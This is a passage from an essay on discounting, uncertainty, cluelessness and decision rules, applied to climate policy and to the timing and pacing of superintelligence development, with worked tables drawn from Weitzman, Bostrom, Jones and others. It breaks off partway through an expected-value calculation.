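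Stern discounted future welfare by 0.1 percent a year to account for the risk of extinction, having rejected discounting for pure impatience. That rate implies about a 10 percent chance of extinction within a century. Discounting for this risk needs no special moral defence, unlike discounting for impatience, because it weights each effect by the probability that it will matter to anyone. But planners can't treat the risk as fixed when their decision would change it. A planner who assumes a fixed 1 percent yearly chance of extinction will give the year 3000 almost no weight, and may then see little point in reducing that chance.

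People also discount later effects because they doubt the forecasts. They may be unsure about the discount rate or the size of the effect, but neither kind of doubt is generally equivalent to a higher rate.

### Uncertainty about the rate

Nobody knows how fast the economy will grow over the next century, so nobody knows the right discount rate. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that planners should therefore average the possible discount factors instead of the possible rates. For example, if the right rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 7 percent and will never change, they should average the discount factors for those two rates instead of discounting at 4 percent.

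| Years ahead | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.932 | 0.961 | 4.0% |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.497 | 0.701 | 3.6% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.001 | 0.184 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 0.050 | almost 0 | 0.025 | 1.2% |

The effective rate is the constant rate that would produce the average weight. It starts near 4 percent, the average of the two rates, and falls towards 1 percent. By the hundredth year, the 7 percent case adds almost nothing, so the average weight is about half the weight at 1 percent. A planner who used 4 percent throughout would give a harm in 100 years a weight of 0.018, about a tenth of what it should be.

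The effective rate declines for later dates only if the uncertainty is about something lasting. If chance picked a new rate every year, high and low years would mostly cancel out, and the effective rate would stay near 4 percent for every date. Uncertainty about long-run growth seems to be of the lasting kind. Some governments have followed Weitzman's reasoning. In 2003 the British Treasury adopted rates that fell from 3.5 percent for the first 30 years to 1 percent after 300 years.

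Uncertainty about the hazard has the same effect. If humanity's yearly chance of extinction is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 2 percent, the effective hazard over the next thousand years is only 0.17 percent a year. People are unlikely to survive that long at the higher rate, so in nearly all the futures where anyone is alive, the hazard was low.

### The Weitzman–Gollier puzzle

In 2004 Christian Gollier pointed out that an equally natural calculation gives the opposite answer. Suppose a project costs $1 now and is certain to pay $20 in 100 years. Under Weitzman's method, the payment is worth 20 × 0.184 = $3.69 today, so the project is a good one. But if the planner invested the dollar instead, after 100 years it would be worth $2.72 at 1 percent or $1,097 at 7 percent, an average of about $550. The project pays far less than that, so it is a bad one by this method. The effective rate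 for year 100 is now 6.3 percent, and for later dates it rises towards the highest possible rate instead of falling towards the lowest, as it does under Weitzman's method.

Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted When Discount Rates Are Uncertain?* (2010). Both simple calculations leave out how much a dollar matters to the people who receive it. If the economy returns 7 percent a year for a century, people will be extremely rich, and a dollar will do them very little good.

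If γ is 1 and people already save sensibly, a dollar in 100 years is worth 1/2.72 of a dollar today at a rate of 1 percent, and 1/1,097 at 7 percent. In today's dollars, choosing the project over the investment gains (20 − 2.72)/2.72 = $6.36 at 1 percent and loses (1,097 − 20)/1,097 = $0.98 at 7 percent. The average is a gain of $2.69, the same as Weitzman's method gives after subtracting the $1 cost. For other values of γ, the planner has to adjust the odds on the two rates, but the two methods still agree and the effective rate still falls towards the lowest one.

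### Why doubt need not make an effect smaller

Companies often add a few percentage points to the discount rate for a risky project. This makes them more careful about uncertain profits but less careful about uncertain harms. At 2 percent, an expected loss of 100 in fifty years has a present value of 37. If an analyst raises the rate to 5 percent because the loss is uncertain, its present value drops to 8, even though the expected loss is still 100.

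Ignorance about an effect widens the range of possible outcomes without necessarily changing their average. If a forecaster expects a harm of 100 and then realises that it could equally well be 0 or 200, the expected harm is still 100. The average can also increase. If the damage from warming grows with the square of the temperature rise, a rise known to be 3 degrees does 9 units of damage, but equal chances of 1 and 5 degrees do (1 + 25)/2 = 13 on average.

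Some kinds of doubt reduce the expected size of a later consequence. If a dam has a 2 percent chance of failing each year, its expected benefits fall by 2 percent a year, and a planner can add that to the discount rate. *Why wait?* includes uncertainty among the things that add to a discount rate, which makes sense when there is a steady chance that a reward will disappear. A forecaster who thinks an effect has only a one-in-ten chance of happening should also count it at a tenth of its size, but that reduction has no particular connection with how many years away the effect is.

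There is a better argument for discounting doubtful forecasts. Noisy estimates tend to be too extreme, so a sensible person moves them towards what usually happens. If b is the base rate for effects of this kind, s is how much their true sizes typically vary around it, f is the forecast and e is the forecast's typical error, a standard statistical formula gives

best estimate = b + w(f − b), where w = s² / (s² + e²)

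Suppose a charity's model predicts that a programme will do 40 units of good in the long run, but similar programmes have averaged 0, with a standard deviation of 10. The best estimate is 20 units if the forecast's typical error is 10, but only 4 if the error is 30. Since errors usually grow the further ahead a forecast looks, lowering estimates in this way can look very much like discounting later consequences.

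As a forecast gets less reliable, the best estimate of an effect moves towards the base rate, which may not be zero. If the model predicts 40 units of damage from a pesticide, and similar pesticides have averaged 60, the best estimate rises to 50 and then to 58 as the forecast gets worse. Past the predictability horizon, the forecast adds nothing, so the best estimate stays at the base rate. A constant discount rate would instead keep shrinking the effect every year.

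Doubt about a forecast is a reason to change the probabilities, not to treat a harm as smaller simply because it is far in the future.

### The dismal theorem

If a wider range of outcomes can increase the expected harm, a wide enough range might increase it without limit. Weitzman proved a result of this kind, which he called the dismal theorem, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). In his model, a planner has to estimate how variable the future is from limited data. However much data she has, some chance remains that the world is far more variable than the record suggests. That chance makes extreme outcomes much more likely than they would be under a bell curve, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail.

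A simplified example shows the difficulty. If γ is 2, an extra dollar does 100 times as much good for someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of normal, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth. Suppose the chances of these falls are 1 in 20 and 1 in 400, and each further tenfold fall is a twentieth as likely as the one before.

| Consumption falls to | Chance | Value of an extra dollar | Chance × value |
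|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 in 20 | 100 | 5 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 400 | 10,000 | 25 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 1,000,000 | 125 |

Each line adds more than the one before, so the total is infinite. A planner who took this literally would give up almost anything today to deliver one guaranteed dollar to the future. If the chances followed a bell curve, they would eventually fall fast enough to make the total finite.

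Weitzman did not think that society should spend everything on preventing disasters. He suggested putting a limit on how bad an outcome can be, based on what people pay to reduce their own risk of death. But the answer then depends on the limit. If consumption can fall no further than a hundredth of normal, the guaranteed dollar is worth about 31 ordinary dollars in the example. If it can fall to a thousandth, the dollar is worth about 156. We are unlikely to learn from observation which limit is right, because the relevant disasters have never happened.

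Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events* (2011) that the theorem needs both a fat tail and a value for extra consumption that rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second assumption implies that people would pay almost anything to remove a tiny chance of extinction, but they don't behave that way. Robert Pindyck argued the same year that if the value of extra consumption has an upper limit, a fat tail does not necessarily make a stronger case for action than a thin one.

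John Horowitz and Andreas Lange criticised the interpretation because the theorem is about the value of the first guaranteed dollar. If society stored enough supplies to keep consumption above a tenth of normal, an extra dollar in the example could never be worth more than 100 ordinary ones, so the total would be finite. A planner should therefore put something aside for the worst cases but does not have to put everything aside.

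Infinite expected losses also make it impossible to compare two dangerous options. If building an advanced AI has an infinite expected loss, and so does leaving humanity exposed to disasters the AI could have prevented, subtracting one from the other gives no answer. The theorem is good evidence that calculations can go badly wrong if they leave out the worst outcomes, but a planner cannot use it to work out how much to spend on preventing those outcomes.

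### How much extinction risk to accept for growth

Economists who have modelled AI usually avoid infinite losses by treating extinction as the loss of all future welfare, which is enormous but finite. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes the economy grow unusually fast but may kill everyone. Society can run it for as long as it likes and then switch it off. If the AI raises consumption by a fraction g each year and has a yearly chance h of causing extinction, society should continue as long as

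g > h × v

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the gain from another year of growth, and the right side is the expected loss from extinction. Jones uses growth of 10 percent, a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent and a starting v of 6. The gain is 10 percent of a year's consumption and the expected loss is 6 percent, so society should switch the AI on.

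As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters relatively more, so v rises. Society should stop when v reaches 10. If γ is 1, that takes 40 years, during which people become 55 times richer and face a total extinction risk of 33 percent. If γ is 2, v reaches 10 after only four and a half years, and the total risk is about 4 percent. If the yearly risk were 2 percent instead of 1, the expected loss would be 12 percent from the start, and society should never switch the AI on.

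Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016) had already developed the idea that safety is a luxury good. Under some assumptions, a society that gets rich enough should slow its growth or redirect research towards saving lives. Leopold Aschenbrenner drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same idea in 2020. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) summarises Aschenbrenner's argument that humanity may be advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth could then improve humanity's long-run chances by shortening this period, even if it raises the risk in the meantime.

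Jones's results change greatly if AI also cures diseases. Extra income becomes less valuable as people get richer, but extra years of life do not lose their value in the same way. A society that would accept only a small risk of extinction for higher income may accept a much larger one if AI would save most of its members from dying of other causes.

### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom, a philosopher best known for his work on the dangers of AI, takes that possibility much further. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 1,400. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching now is better than never launching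 when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any x below about 97 percent. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years to life, the limit would be 33 percent.

People can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In Bostrom's timing model, a person's yearly risk of death is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one, and the risk that the launch kills everyone shrinks at a steady rate s. Waiting reduces that risk, but some people die before they can benefit. Life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to

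(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

If safety research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk every year, s is about 0.105 and the threshold is 18.6 percent. At an initial risk of 5 percent, people should launch at once. At 20 percent they should wait about eight months, and at 50 percent a little over nine years.

Bostrom then adds a yearly discount rate of 3 percent for pure impatience, assumes life is twice as good after the launch, and allows for the possibility that extra years matter less to people who already have many. The table shows how long people should wait as he adds each change. "Progress" is the share of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year.

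| | 20% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 10% progress | 80% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 1% progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | launch at once |
| Adding a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 29.1 years |
| Adding a better life afterwards | launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | launch at once |
| Adding diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 4.4 years |

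Discounting makes people wait longer in the second row because the main benefit is centuries of extra life, most of which are far away, while the people who might die in a failed launch would lose the years just ahead of them. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can instead favour an earlier launch, because waiting postpones the improvement.

The delays also depend heavily on the pace of safety research. A long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and often pointless if it is very slow, so the longest delays come when the initial risk is high and progress is slow but useful. With a 95 percent initial risk and 1 percent progress, the basic model gives a wait of about 31 years. The table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists 14.3 years, an error that a reader corrected in the comments on the paper. How much safety research a delay would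 produce is a separate question.

Bostrom expects progress to be fastest just after developers have a system that could be launched, because researchers can then test the real thing. In one version of the model, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about four months, then 25 percent for a year, then more slowly. In that version, the best pause is 1.3 years whether the risk starts at 20 or 50 percent. He therefore favours moving quickly until a system is ready, then slowing down before using it widely. He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries or become permanent.

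Several of Bostrom's assumptions favour an early launch. One is that without superintelligence, people will continue to die at about the present rate. If ordinary medicine were about to reduce age-related decline by 90 percent, he says, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer system, since most people alive today could expect to live that long. The average also hides conflicts of interest between people with different life expectancies. By his formula, with 10 percent progress, a person with nine years to live should want to launch at once even at a 50 percent risk, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait about four years at a 20 percent risk.

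### What changes when future people count

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now. In his model, human extinction is bad because about eight billion people lose the rest of their lives, and the loss of later generations adds nothing. A commenter on the online version pointed out that in the simplest model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97 percent of people. Most people would find the second option appalling, but it would leave survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the calculation shows when a launch would increase life expectancy, and that he did not mean to call such a risk acceptable.

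In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's calculation of life expectancy for people alive today ignores that many of them care about future generations. He finds the omission especially odd because Bostrom's earlier work helped make the far future a central concern in philosophy. He also criticizes Bostrom's paper for not discussing consent, and argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the agreement of at least "a solid majority of the world's population".

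Bostrom defended the restriction in the comments. He thinks the interests of existing people deserve some weight, though they are not all that matters, and that it is useful to work out what follows from them alone. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. That is probably true of governments, but it doesn't follow that they would be right to ignore extinction.

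Another reader tested how much the restriction matters by assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20 percent initial risk and 10 percent progress, the wait rises from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from almost 19 percent to about 6 percent. The other combinations in the basic model all gave delays of at least four years.

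Bostrom's formula gives an even larger change if the aim is to maximise the chance that civilisation survives. The planner then replaces the 2.5 percent yearly risk of an individual's death with the yearly risk that some other catastrophe destroys civilisation, and sets m₁ to zero. If that risk is 0.1 percent, as Carlsmith assumed when he estimated what a year's delay is worth, the launch should wait until the risk from AI has fallen to about 0.9 percent. The wait is 29 years instead of eight months if the risk from AI starts at 20 percent, and about 38 years instead of nine years if it starts at 50 percent.

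Most of the hurry therefore comes from counting only existing people, at least when safety research makes steady progress. But at the present death rate, about 1.8 billion more people would die during the 29-year wait than during the eight-month one, and a successful superintelligence might have saved many of them.

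## Setting aside effects that nobody can judge

Discounting can make a later effect count for less, but it can't turn a harm into a benefit, so it is little help to someone who doesn't know which of the two to expect. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that people are in this position about nearly everything they do. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an online reply with the same title as Lenman's paper, summarizes his argument: nobody has any idea what the long-term effects of their actions will be, so consequentialism, the view that only consequences make an action right or wrong, can't guide people the way an adequate ethical theory must. The reply objects that something can matter even if people can't keep track of it. That may save the theory, but a person who cares about consequences still has to decide what to do.

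### When unknown effects cancel out

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves considers someone who stops on the way home to help an old woman across the road. This delays a few other people by seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and even so short a delay is enough to change which child it is. The effects of a different child's life will spread for thousands of years and almost certainly matter more than the help did. Greaves expects such effects to multiply over time, whereas Moore had suggested that they dwindle.

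The good and bad effects are also very unlikely to nearly cancel out. If each of n independent effects is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the typical size of the total grows with √n. With 10,000 effects, it is about 100, either positive or negative. So nobody can know whether helping the woman will turn out for the best.

We can still compare the expected value of the two options. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past does. If each story has probability p and the dictator does harm X, the two contribute pX − pX = 0 to the difference between the options. That leaves only the foreseeable benefit, so the person should help. Greaves calls this "simple" cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) also finds Lenman too pessimistic, arguing on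 statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others.

Greaves's argument relies on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when there is no more reason to expect one than another. The principle is easy to misuse. It could make the chance that a book taken from an unseen shelf is red one in two, because the book is either red or not, or one in ten, because there are ten colours. The analyst who split the drought into two futures had the same problem. Greaves accepts that nobody has a general version of the principle that works. But the stories about the dictator come in pairs that differ only in which action starts them, so giving the two stories in a pair equal weight is not arbitrary.

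### When they don't

People face complex cluelessness when they have weighty reasons on both sides of a decision and cannot balance them against each other. Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which gives out insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators rank it highly based on estimates of how many deaths of children under five the nets prevent. But a child who survives adds one person to the population for perhaps sixty years, and may have children too. Lower child mortality also affects how many children families have, in ways that are hard to estimate. Even if the population grows, there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad. Foreign money for health care may also make governments less willing to provide it themselves.

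These reasons do not come in matching pairs. For example, the case that the world is overpopulated uses different evidence from the case that it is underpopulated, so a person need not give them equal weight. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than she believes.

Greaves points out that choosing a career, having children and going to war have the same structure as buying bednets. Most people make such choices without feeling paralysed, and she leaves open whether people who worry about bednets are making a mistake.

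### Beliefs with more than one probability

Imprecise probabilities are one way to represent complex cluelessness. They replace a single probability assignment with the set of all assignments that the evidence allows. One option is better than another only if its expected value is at least as high on every assignment in the set and higher on at least one.

In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) describe a simplified choice between donating bednets and donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. The nets are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise get malaria, and the wish is worth 1 to a sick child. The future is worth −100 if humanity runs out of resources and 50 if it doesn't. Suppose the chance of running out is 0.3 if the donor pays for the wish. If the donor buys nets, the population changes, and the evidence is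 consistent with a chance of either 0.2 or 0.8.

| | Child at risk of malaria | Sick child | Future | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets, if the chance is 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Nets, if the chance is 0.8 | 10 | 0 | −70 | −60 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The nets are better on one assignment and worse on the other, so neither option ranks above the other and the donor may choose either. This differs from a tie, which any extra benefit would break. If the nets saved two children instead of one, their total would be 40 or −50, and the options would still be unranked. The direct benefit would have to rise from 10 to more than 76 for the nets to be better on both assignments.

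### Deciding on what is left

Many people feel that the donor should buy the nets anyway, because they clearly help the child, even though their effect on the future is unclear. Kollin and colleagues try to turn this feeling into a rule, which they call bracketing. The first step is to divide the world into locations of value, which might be people, short episodes in people's lives or regions of space and time.

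In the bottom-up version, the donor asks which option is better for each location separately. She leaves out any location for which the assignments differ on which is better, and adds up the rest. In the top-down version, she looks for the largest groups of locations for which she can compare the options' totals, and picks an option if it is at least as good for all of those groups and better for at least one. Here, both versions leave out the future and count only the two children, for whom the nets are worth 10 and the wish is worth 1, so she should buy the nets.

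Bracketing keeps an effect if its direction is clear and drops it otherwise, whether the effect comes next week or in a thousand years. Discounting for doubt, by contrast, usually gives an effect less weight the later it comes.

The two versions can give different answers. Suppose a donor must choose between two grants whose benefits depend on whether a river floods, and the evidence is consistent with any probability of a flood from 0 to 1.

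| | River floods | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| First grant | Ann 1, Ben 10 | Ann 1, Cara 10 |
| Second grant | Cara 20 | Ben 20 |

Ben and Cara might each do better under either grant, so a donor using bottom-up bracketing leaves both of them out, considers only Ann, and chooses the first grant. But the second grant does 20 units of good whatever the river does, and the first does only 11. A donor using top-down bracketing considers all three people together and chooses the second grant, which is why Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down method.

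### Problems with bracketing

The largest groups may disagree with one another. Kollin and colleagues' version of the bednet example has this problem, apparently by mistake. They use 0.3 instead of 0.2 as the lower chance of running out of resources after buying nets. The future is then never better off with the nets and is worse off on most assignments, so it no longer drops out. The nets are better for the two children together, while the wish is better for the sick child and the future together. Adding the remaining location to either group makes its total impossible to compare. By their own definitions, this modest change in one probability leaves bracketing with no answer, though they report that bracketing recommends the nets.

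Bracketing can also rank options in a circle, as in this example from the paper, with names added.

| | River floods | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Ann 2, Ben 2 | Ann 2, Ben 10 |
| Option B | Ann 1, Ben 20 | Ann 1, Ben 2 |
| Option C | Ann 0, Ben 10 | Ann 0, Ben 20 |

Between A and B, the direction of the effect on Ben depends on the flood, so only Ann counts and A is better. For the same reason, B is better than C. But in either case Ben gains more from having C instead of A than Ann loses, so C is better than A. A person who followed these rankings one step at a time might pay for a series of swaps and end up worse off than if she had made none. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by having her first discard any plan that includes a step she can already tell is worse overall, then compare the remaining plans as wholes. They are not confident that this is the best solution. It may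 fail to recommend gathering information that would show which effects to leave out, even when doing so seems clearly sensible.

They also have not settled what the locations of value should be. People are the obvious choice, but today's decisions affect who will be born, and it is hard to say whether an option is better for someone who exists only if the donor picks it. Regions of space and time avoid that difficulty, but a region has no welfare of its own, so it is not obvious why anyone should base a moral decision on what is best for a region.

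### Making a best guess

Lewis, in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, thinks people should settle on a single best guess, however rough, and maximise expected value. If the donor's best guess is that buying nets leaves a 0.3 chance of running out of resources, the nets are worth 15 and she should buy them. If her best guess is 0.5, they are worth −15 and she should pay for the wish. The nets are the better choice only if her guess is below 0.36.

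Lewis objects that with a set of probabilities, any single assignment can block a conclusion that all the others support. People usually find some assignments more plausible than others, and ignoring this seems wasteful. A set can also be very slow to respond to evidence. Suppose a person starts with every possible view about the bias of a coin and then sees it land heads a thousand times. Some of those views were so extreme at the start that a thousand heads barely change them, so the set's probabilities of heads on the next toss still range from almost 0 to almost 1.

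Lewis also appeals to the record of forecasters. In December 2017, he gave a 10 percent chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019, though he knew little about the politics of the 27 countries. No country scheduled one. Forecasts are given an error score, where lower is better and always answering 50 percent to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. Lewis averaged about 0.23 over all his forecasts, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions. He concludes that rough guesses about complicated matters are better than refusing to guess, and that questions about the long run differ only in degree.

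That is good evidence about questions that can be answered within a year or two, but much weaker evidence about questions beyond the predictability horizon. Nobody has even a base rate for how larger populations affect the next thousand years.

Lewis's more useful suggestion is to study some long-run questions further before choosing. He thinks simple and complex cluelessness differ mainly in whether more thought would help. A person could study for years without learning how to move her hand to prevent hurricanes. But her opinion on whether economic growth is good in the long run is fragile, meaning that a week's work would probably change it. Lewis thinks donors spend too much time refining estimates of how many deaths the nets prevent and too little on larger questions like this one. As with quasi-option value, the usefulness of the advice depends on the chance of learning something that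 would change the decision.

### The argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the inventors of bracketing, thinks that more study will not usually make a best guess about the long run reliable. For an essay competition, Tremlett and Aldred (2026) set out his argument in *Announcing*. The argument concerns impartial choices, which count everyone's welfare equally, whenever and wherever they live.

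- To prefer an option on impartial grounds, a person must have reason to expect better total consequences from it. It is not enough that it seems promising.
- If her understanding of the consequences is too coarse, she should not force herself to say which option is better.
- Her understanding is that coarse, whether she builds a model or relies on judgement, largely because she has not thought of most of the consequences.

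It follows that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. The conservationist's decision about the moth shows how this could happen. Releasing the moth was the better choice if v*, the value of an unforeseeable surprise, was above −405. If the evidence allows any v* from −1,000 to 1,000, v* could be on either side of −405, so neither option can be ranked above the other.

She could assume that the unknown effects cancel out, as they do for the old woman. DiGiovanni, in a summary also called *Cluelessness*, replies that discovering a new consequence should change her view of those still undiscovered, so she has no reason to expect an exact balance. A commenter answers that she should then revise her estimate and act on it. That is sensible when she has a record of past surprises, as with animals that people brought to Australia, but without one she may not know which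 way to revise.

DiGiovanni's main complaint about best guesses is that they are arbitrary, because a person picks one number over many others for no reason. A reader of the competition announcement replied that every belief eventually rests on something without a further reason. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) makes a related comparison with radical scepticism. Someone who gave up every belief a determined sceptic would not grant would have hardly any left. The comparison shows that people can't demand proof of everything, but it does not show that their long-range guesses are any good, because nobody has ever tested a forecast about the year 3000, whereas people test their belief in the external world all day.

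Aldred (2026) reports in *Results* that the competition drew 76 essays. The judges were DiGiovanni, Clifton and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, all of whom have written in defence of cluelessness. They awarded the three ordinary prizes but withheld a prize of up to $50,000 for an exceptional entry, and said their minds had not changed much.

One winning essay defends the bottom-up version of bracketing. It argues that reasons to help come from individual people, so if one person has a complaint against one option and nobody else has a clear complaint against either option, the total should not override that person's complaint. DiGiovanni moved towards this view but doubts it will give much guidance. The nets are probably good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and bracketing by person does not remove all of these effects.

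In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) proposes degrees of preference in place of a veto. One formula in the essay divides the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges of expected value by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. In the bednet example, this is (−15 − 6)/(45 + 0), or about −0.47, a moderate preference for the wish. Bracketing recommends the nets in the same case. One judge objected that the formula depends entirely on the endpoints of these ranges, which nobody knows.

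The remaining winning essay accepts imprecise probabilities but shows that they can rule out more options than they seem to. Suppose A is worth 10 on one probability assignment and 0 on another, B is worth 0 and 10, and C is worth 4 on both. C is not best on either assignment, and tossing a coin between A and B has an expected value of 5 on both, so a person should not choose C. The essay suggests choosing an option that is the single best on at least one assignment. A judge thought being best on one assignment was very thin support for an option. Staying at a fairly responsible AI company might be best on one assignment and terrible on another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause.

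### Whether an AI catastrophe in the next few years counts

Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours work that helps people soon, since the direction of effects is usually clearer in the near future. Donors and governments may still have reason to consider AI catastrophe. People often discuss it as a threat to the far future, but a catastrophe in 2030 would kill people who are alive now. Greaves counts even a very unlikely effect as foreseeable if the choice changes its probability in a definite direction. By that test, the catastrophe counts if people can tell which policy makes it less likely.

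Carlsmith estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year is worthwhile for people now alive if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by about 1 percentage point. If the evidence is consistent only with cuts of 2 to 5 points, the delay is better for them, and we can conclude this without considering their descendants. But Amodei fears that a halt would let authoritarian states build superintelligence first. If the evidence is also consistent with a 1-point increase in the risk, it is unclear whether the delay makes catastrophe more or less likely, so bracketing leaves the catastrophe out.

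What remains then depends on what we treat as the locations of value. If they are whole people, almost nobody is left, because nearly everyone alive is at risk. If they are short episodes and the danger is at least a year away, next year's benefits from faster AI still count but the later catastrophe does not, so bracketing favours developing AI at full speed. It would be strange to set the pace of AI by next year's products because the risk of extinction was too hard to judge.

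Kollin and colleagues doubt that anyone can tell how efforts to prevent catastrophe will affect the far future. They cite Simon Friederich, who argues that such efforts can backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, for example, and research on new pathogens might help someone make a weapon. Greaves and William MacAskill are more confident. They do not think any reasonable assignment of probabilities implies that work on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100.

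Effects over the next few years should be easier to judge because fewer things can intervene, and easier still for narrow measures than for the overall pace of AI. Better defences against epidemics would protect people now alive whether or not AI made an outbreak more likely. A government that used bracketing could therefore support such defences with some confidence, but it could support a long halt only if it could first rule out that halting makes catastrophe more likely.

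## One decision about AI under each rule

A government deciding how fast its companies may develop AI can go at full speed, pace development, or halt it for many years. Suppose it faces one of four futures and doesn't know which:

- Safe anyway: advanced AI will be safe however fast companies build it.
- Fixable: advanced AI is dangerous, but researchers can make it safe if they get more time.
- Unfixable: advanced AI is dangerous, and pacing will not give researchers enough time.
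- Careless rival: a less careful country is close behind and will overtake anyone who slows down.

The table gives each choice an invented score in each future, from 0 for a catastrophe to 100 for safe superintelligence that arrives early.

| | Safe anyway | Fixable | Unfixable | Careless rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Pacing | 85 | 80 | 5 | 45 |
| Prolonged halt | 40 | 40 | 40 | 25 |

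Pacing loses only 15 points if AI is safe anyway, because people would still get most of the benefits. Under one proposal from Lifland and colleagues, companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for published safety research. The Institute for Progress (IFP) thinks AI might still improve much faster under pacing than it does today.

A halt has larger drawbacks. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a country that signed a treaty to halt AI might forgo economic, scientific, medical and military benefits, and might fall behind countries that ignored the treaty. If the country wrongly refused to sign, the result would be human extinction.

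Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, explain that nearly all researchers agree the government should first discard any option if another does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. This step removes none of the three options here, because each is best in some future. Full speed is best if AI is safe anyway or a careless rival is close behind, pacing is best if the danger can be fixed, and a halt is best if it can't.

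### Choosing without probabilities

The worst scores are 0 for full speed, 5 for pacing and 25 for the halt, so a government using maximin chooses the halt. That choice depends on the halt preventing a catastrophe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that hardware and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that lifting it would set off sudden and more dangerous advances. If this cut the halt's score in the unfixable future from 40 to below 5, the government would choose pacing instead.

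For minimax regret, the government subtracts each score from the best score in the same column.

| | Safe anyway | Fixable | Unfixable | Careless rival | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| Pacing | 15 | 0 | 35 | 25 | 35 |
| Prolonged halt | 60 | 40 | 0 | 45 | 60 |

Pacing has the smallest maximum regret, so minimax regret selects it. This rule and maximin lead to the same choice only in special cases, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), though people sometimes confuse them. Dominitz and Manski trace minimax regret to Leonard Savage, who proposed it in 1951 because he thought maximin too pessimistic. Minimax regret does not always favour the middle course. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applied it to climate policies derived from 100 different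 models, and the resulting policy cut emissions faster.

The choice under minimax regret depends on how good life would be under a halt. Suppose a halted world is worth h instead of 40 in the three futures without a careless rival. Pacing's largest regret is then h − 5, in the unfixable future, where it fails. The halt's largest regret is 100 − h, in the future where AI was safe anyway. Under this rule, the government should switch to a halt once h is above 52.5. Someone who thinks humanity could live quite well without superintelligence may easily put h that high.

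A government that wants only a good enough result can count the futures in which each choice reaches its threshold.

| Lowest acceptable score | Full speed | Pacing | Prolonged halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 30 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 45 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 90 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

At a threshold of 20 the halt is best, and at 30 it ties with pacing. The halt scores 25 if a careless rival overtakes the government, which meets the first threshold but not the second. A government that accepts nothing below 90 should go at full speed.

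### Expected value and the chance of danger

Suppose two advisers each give the government probabilities for the four futures. The worried adviser's are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, in the order of the table.

- Full speed: 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 70 = 57
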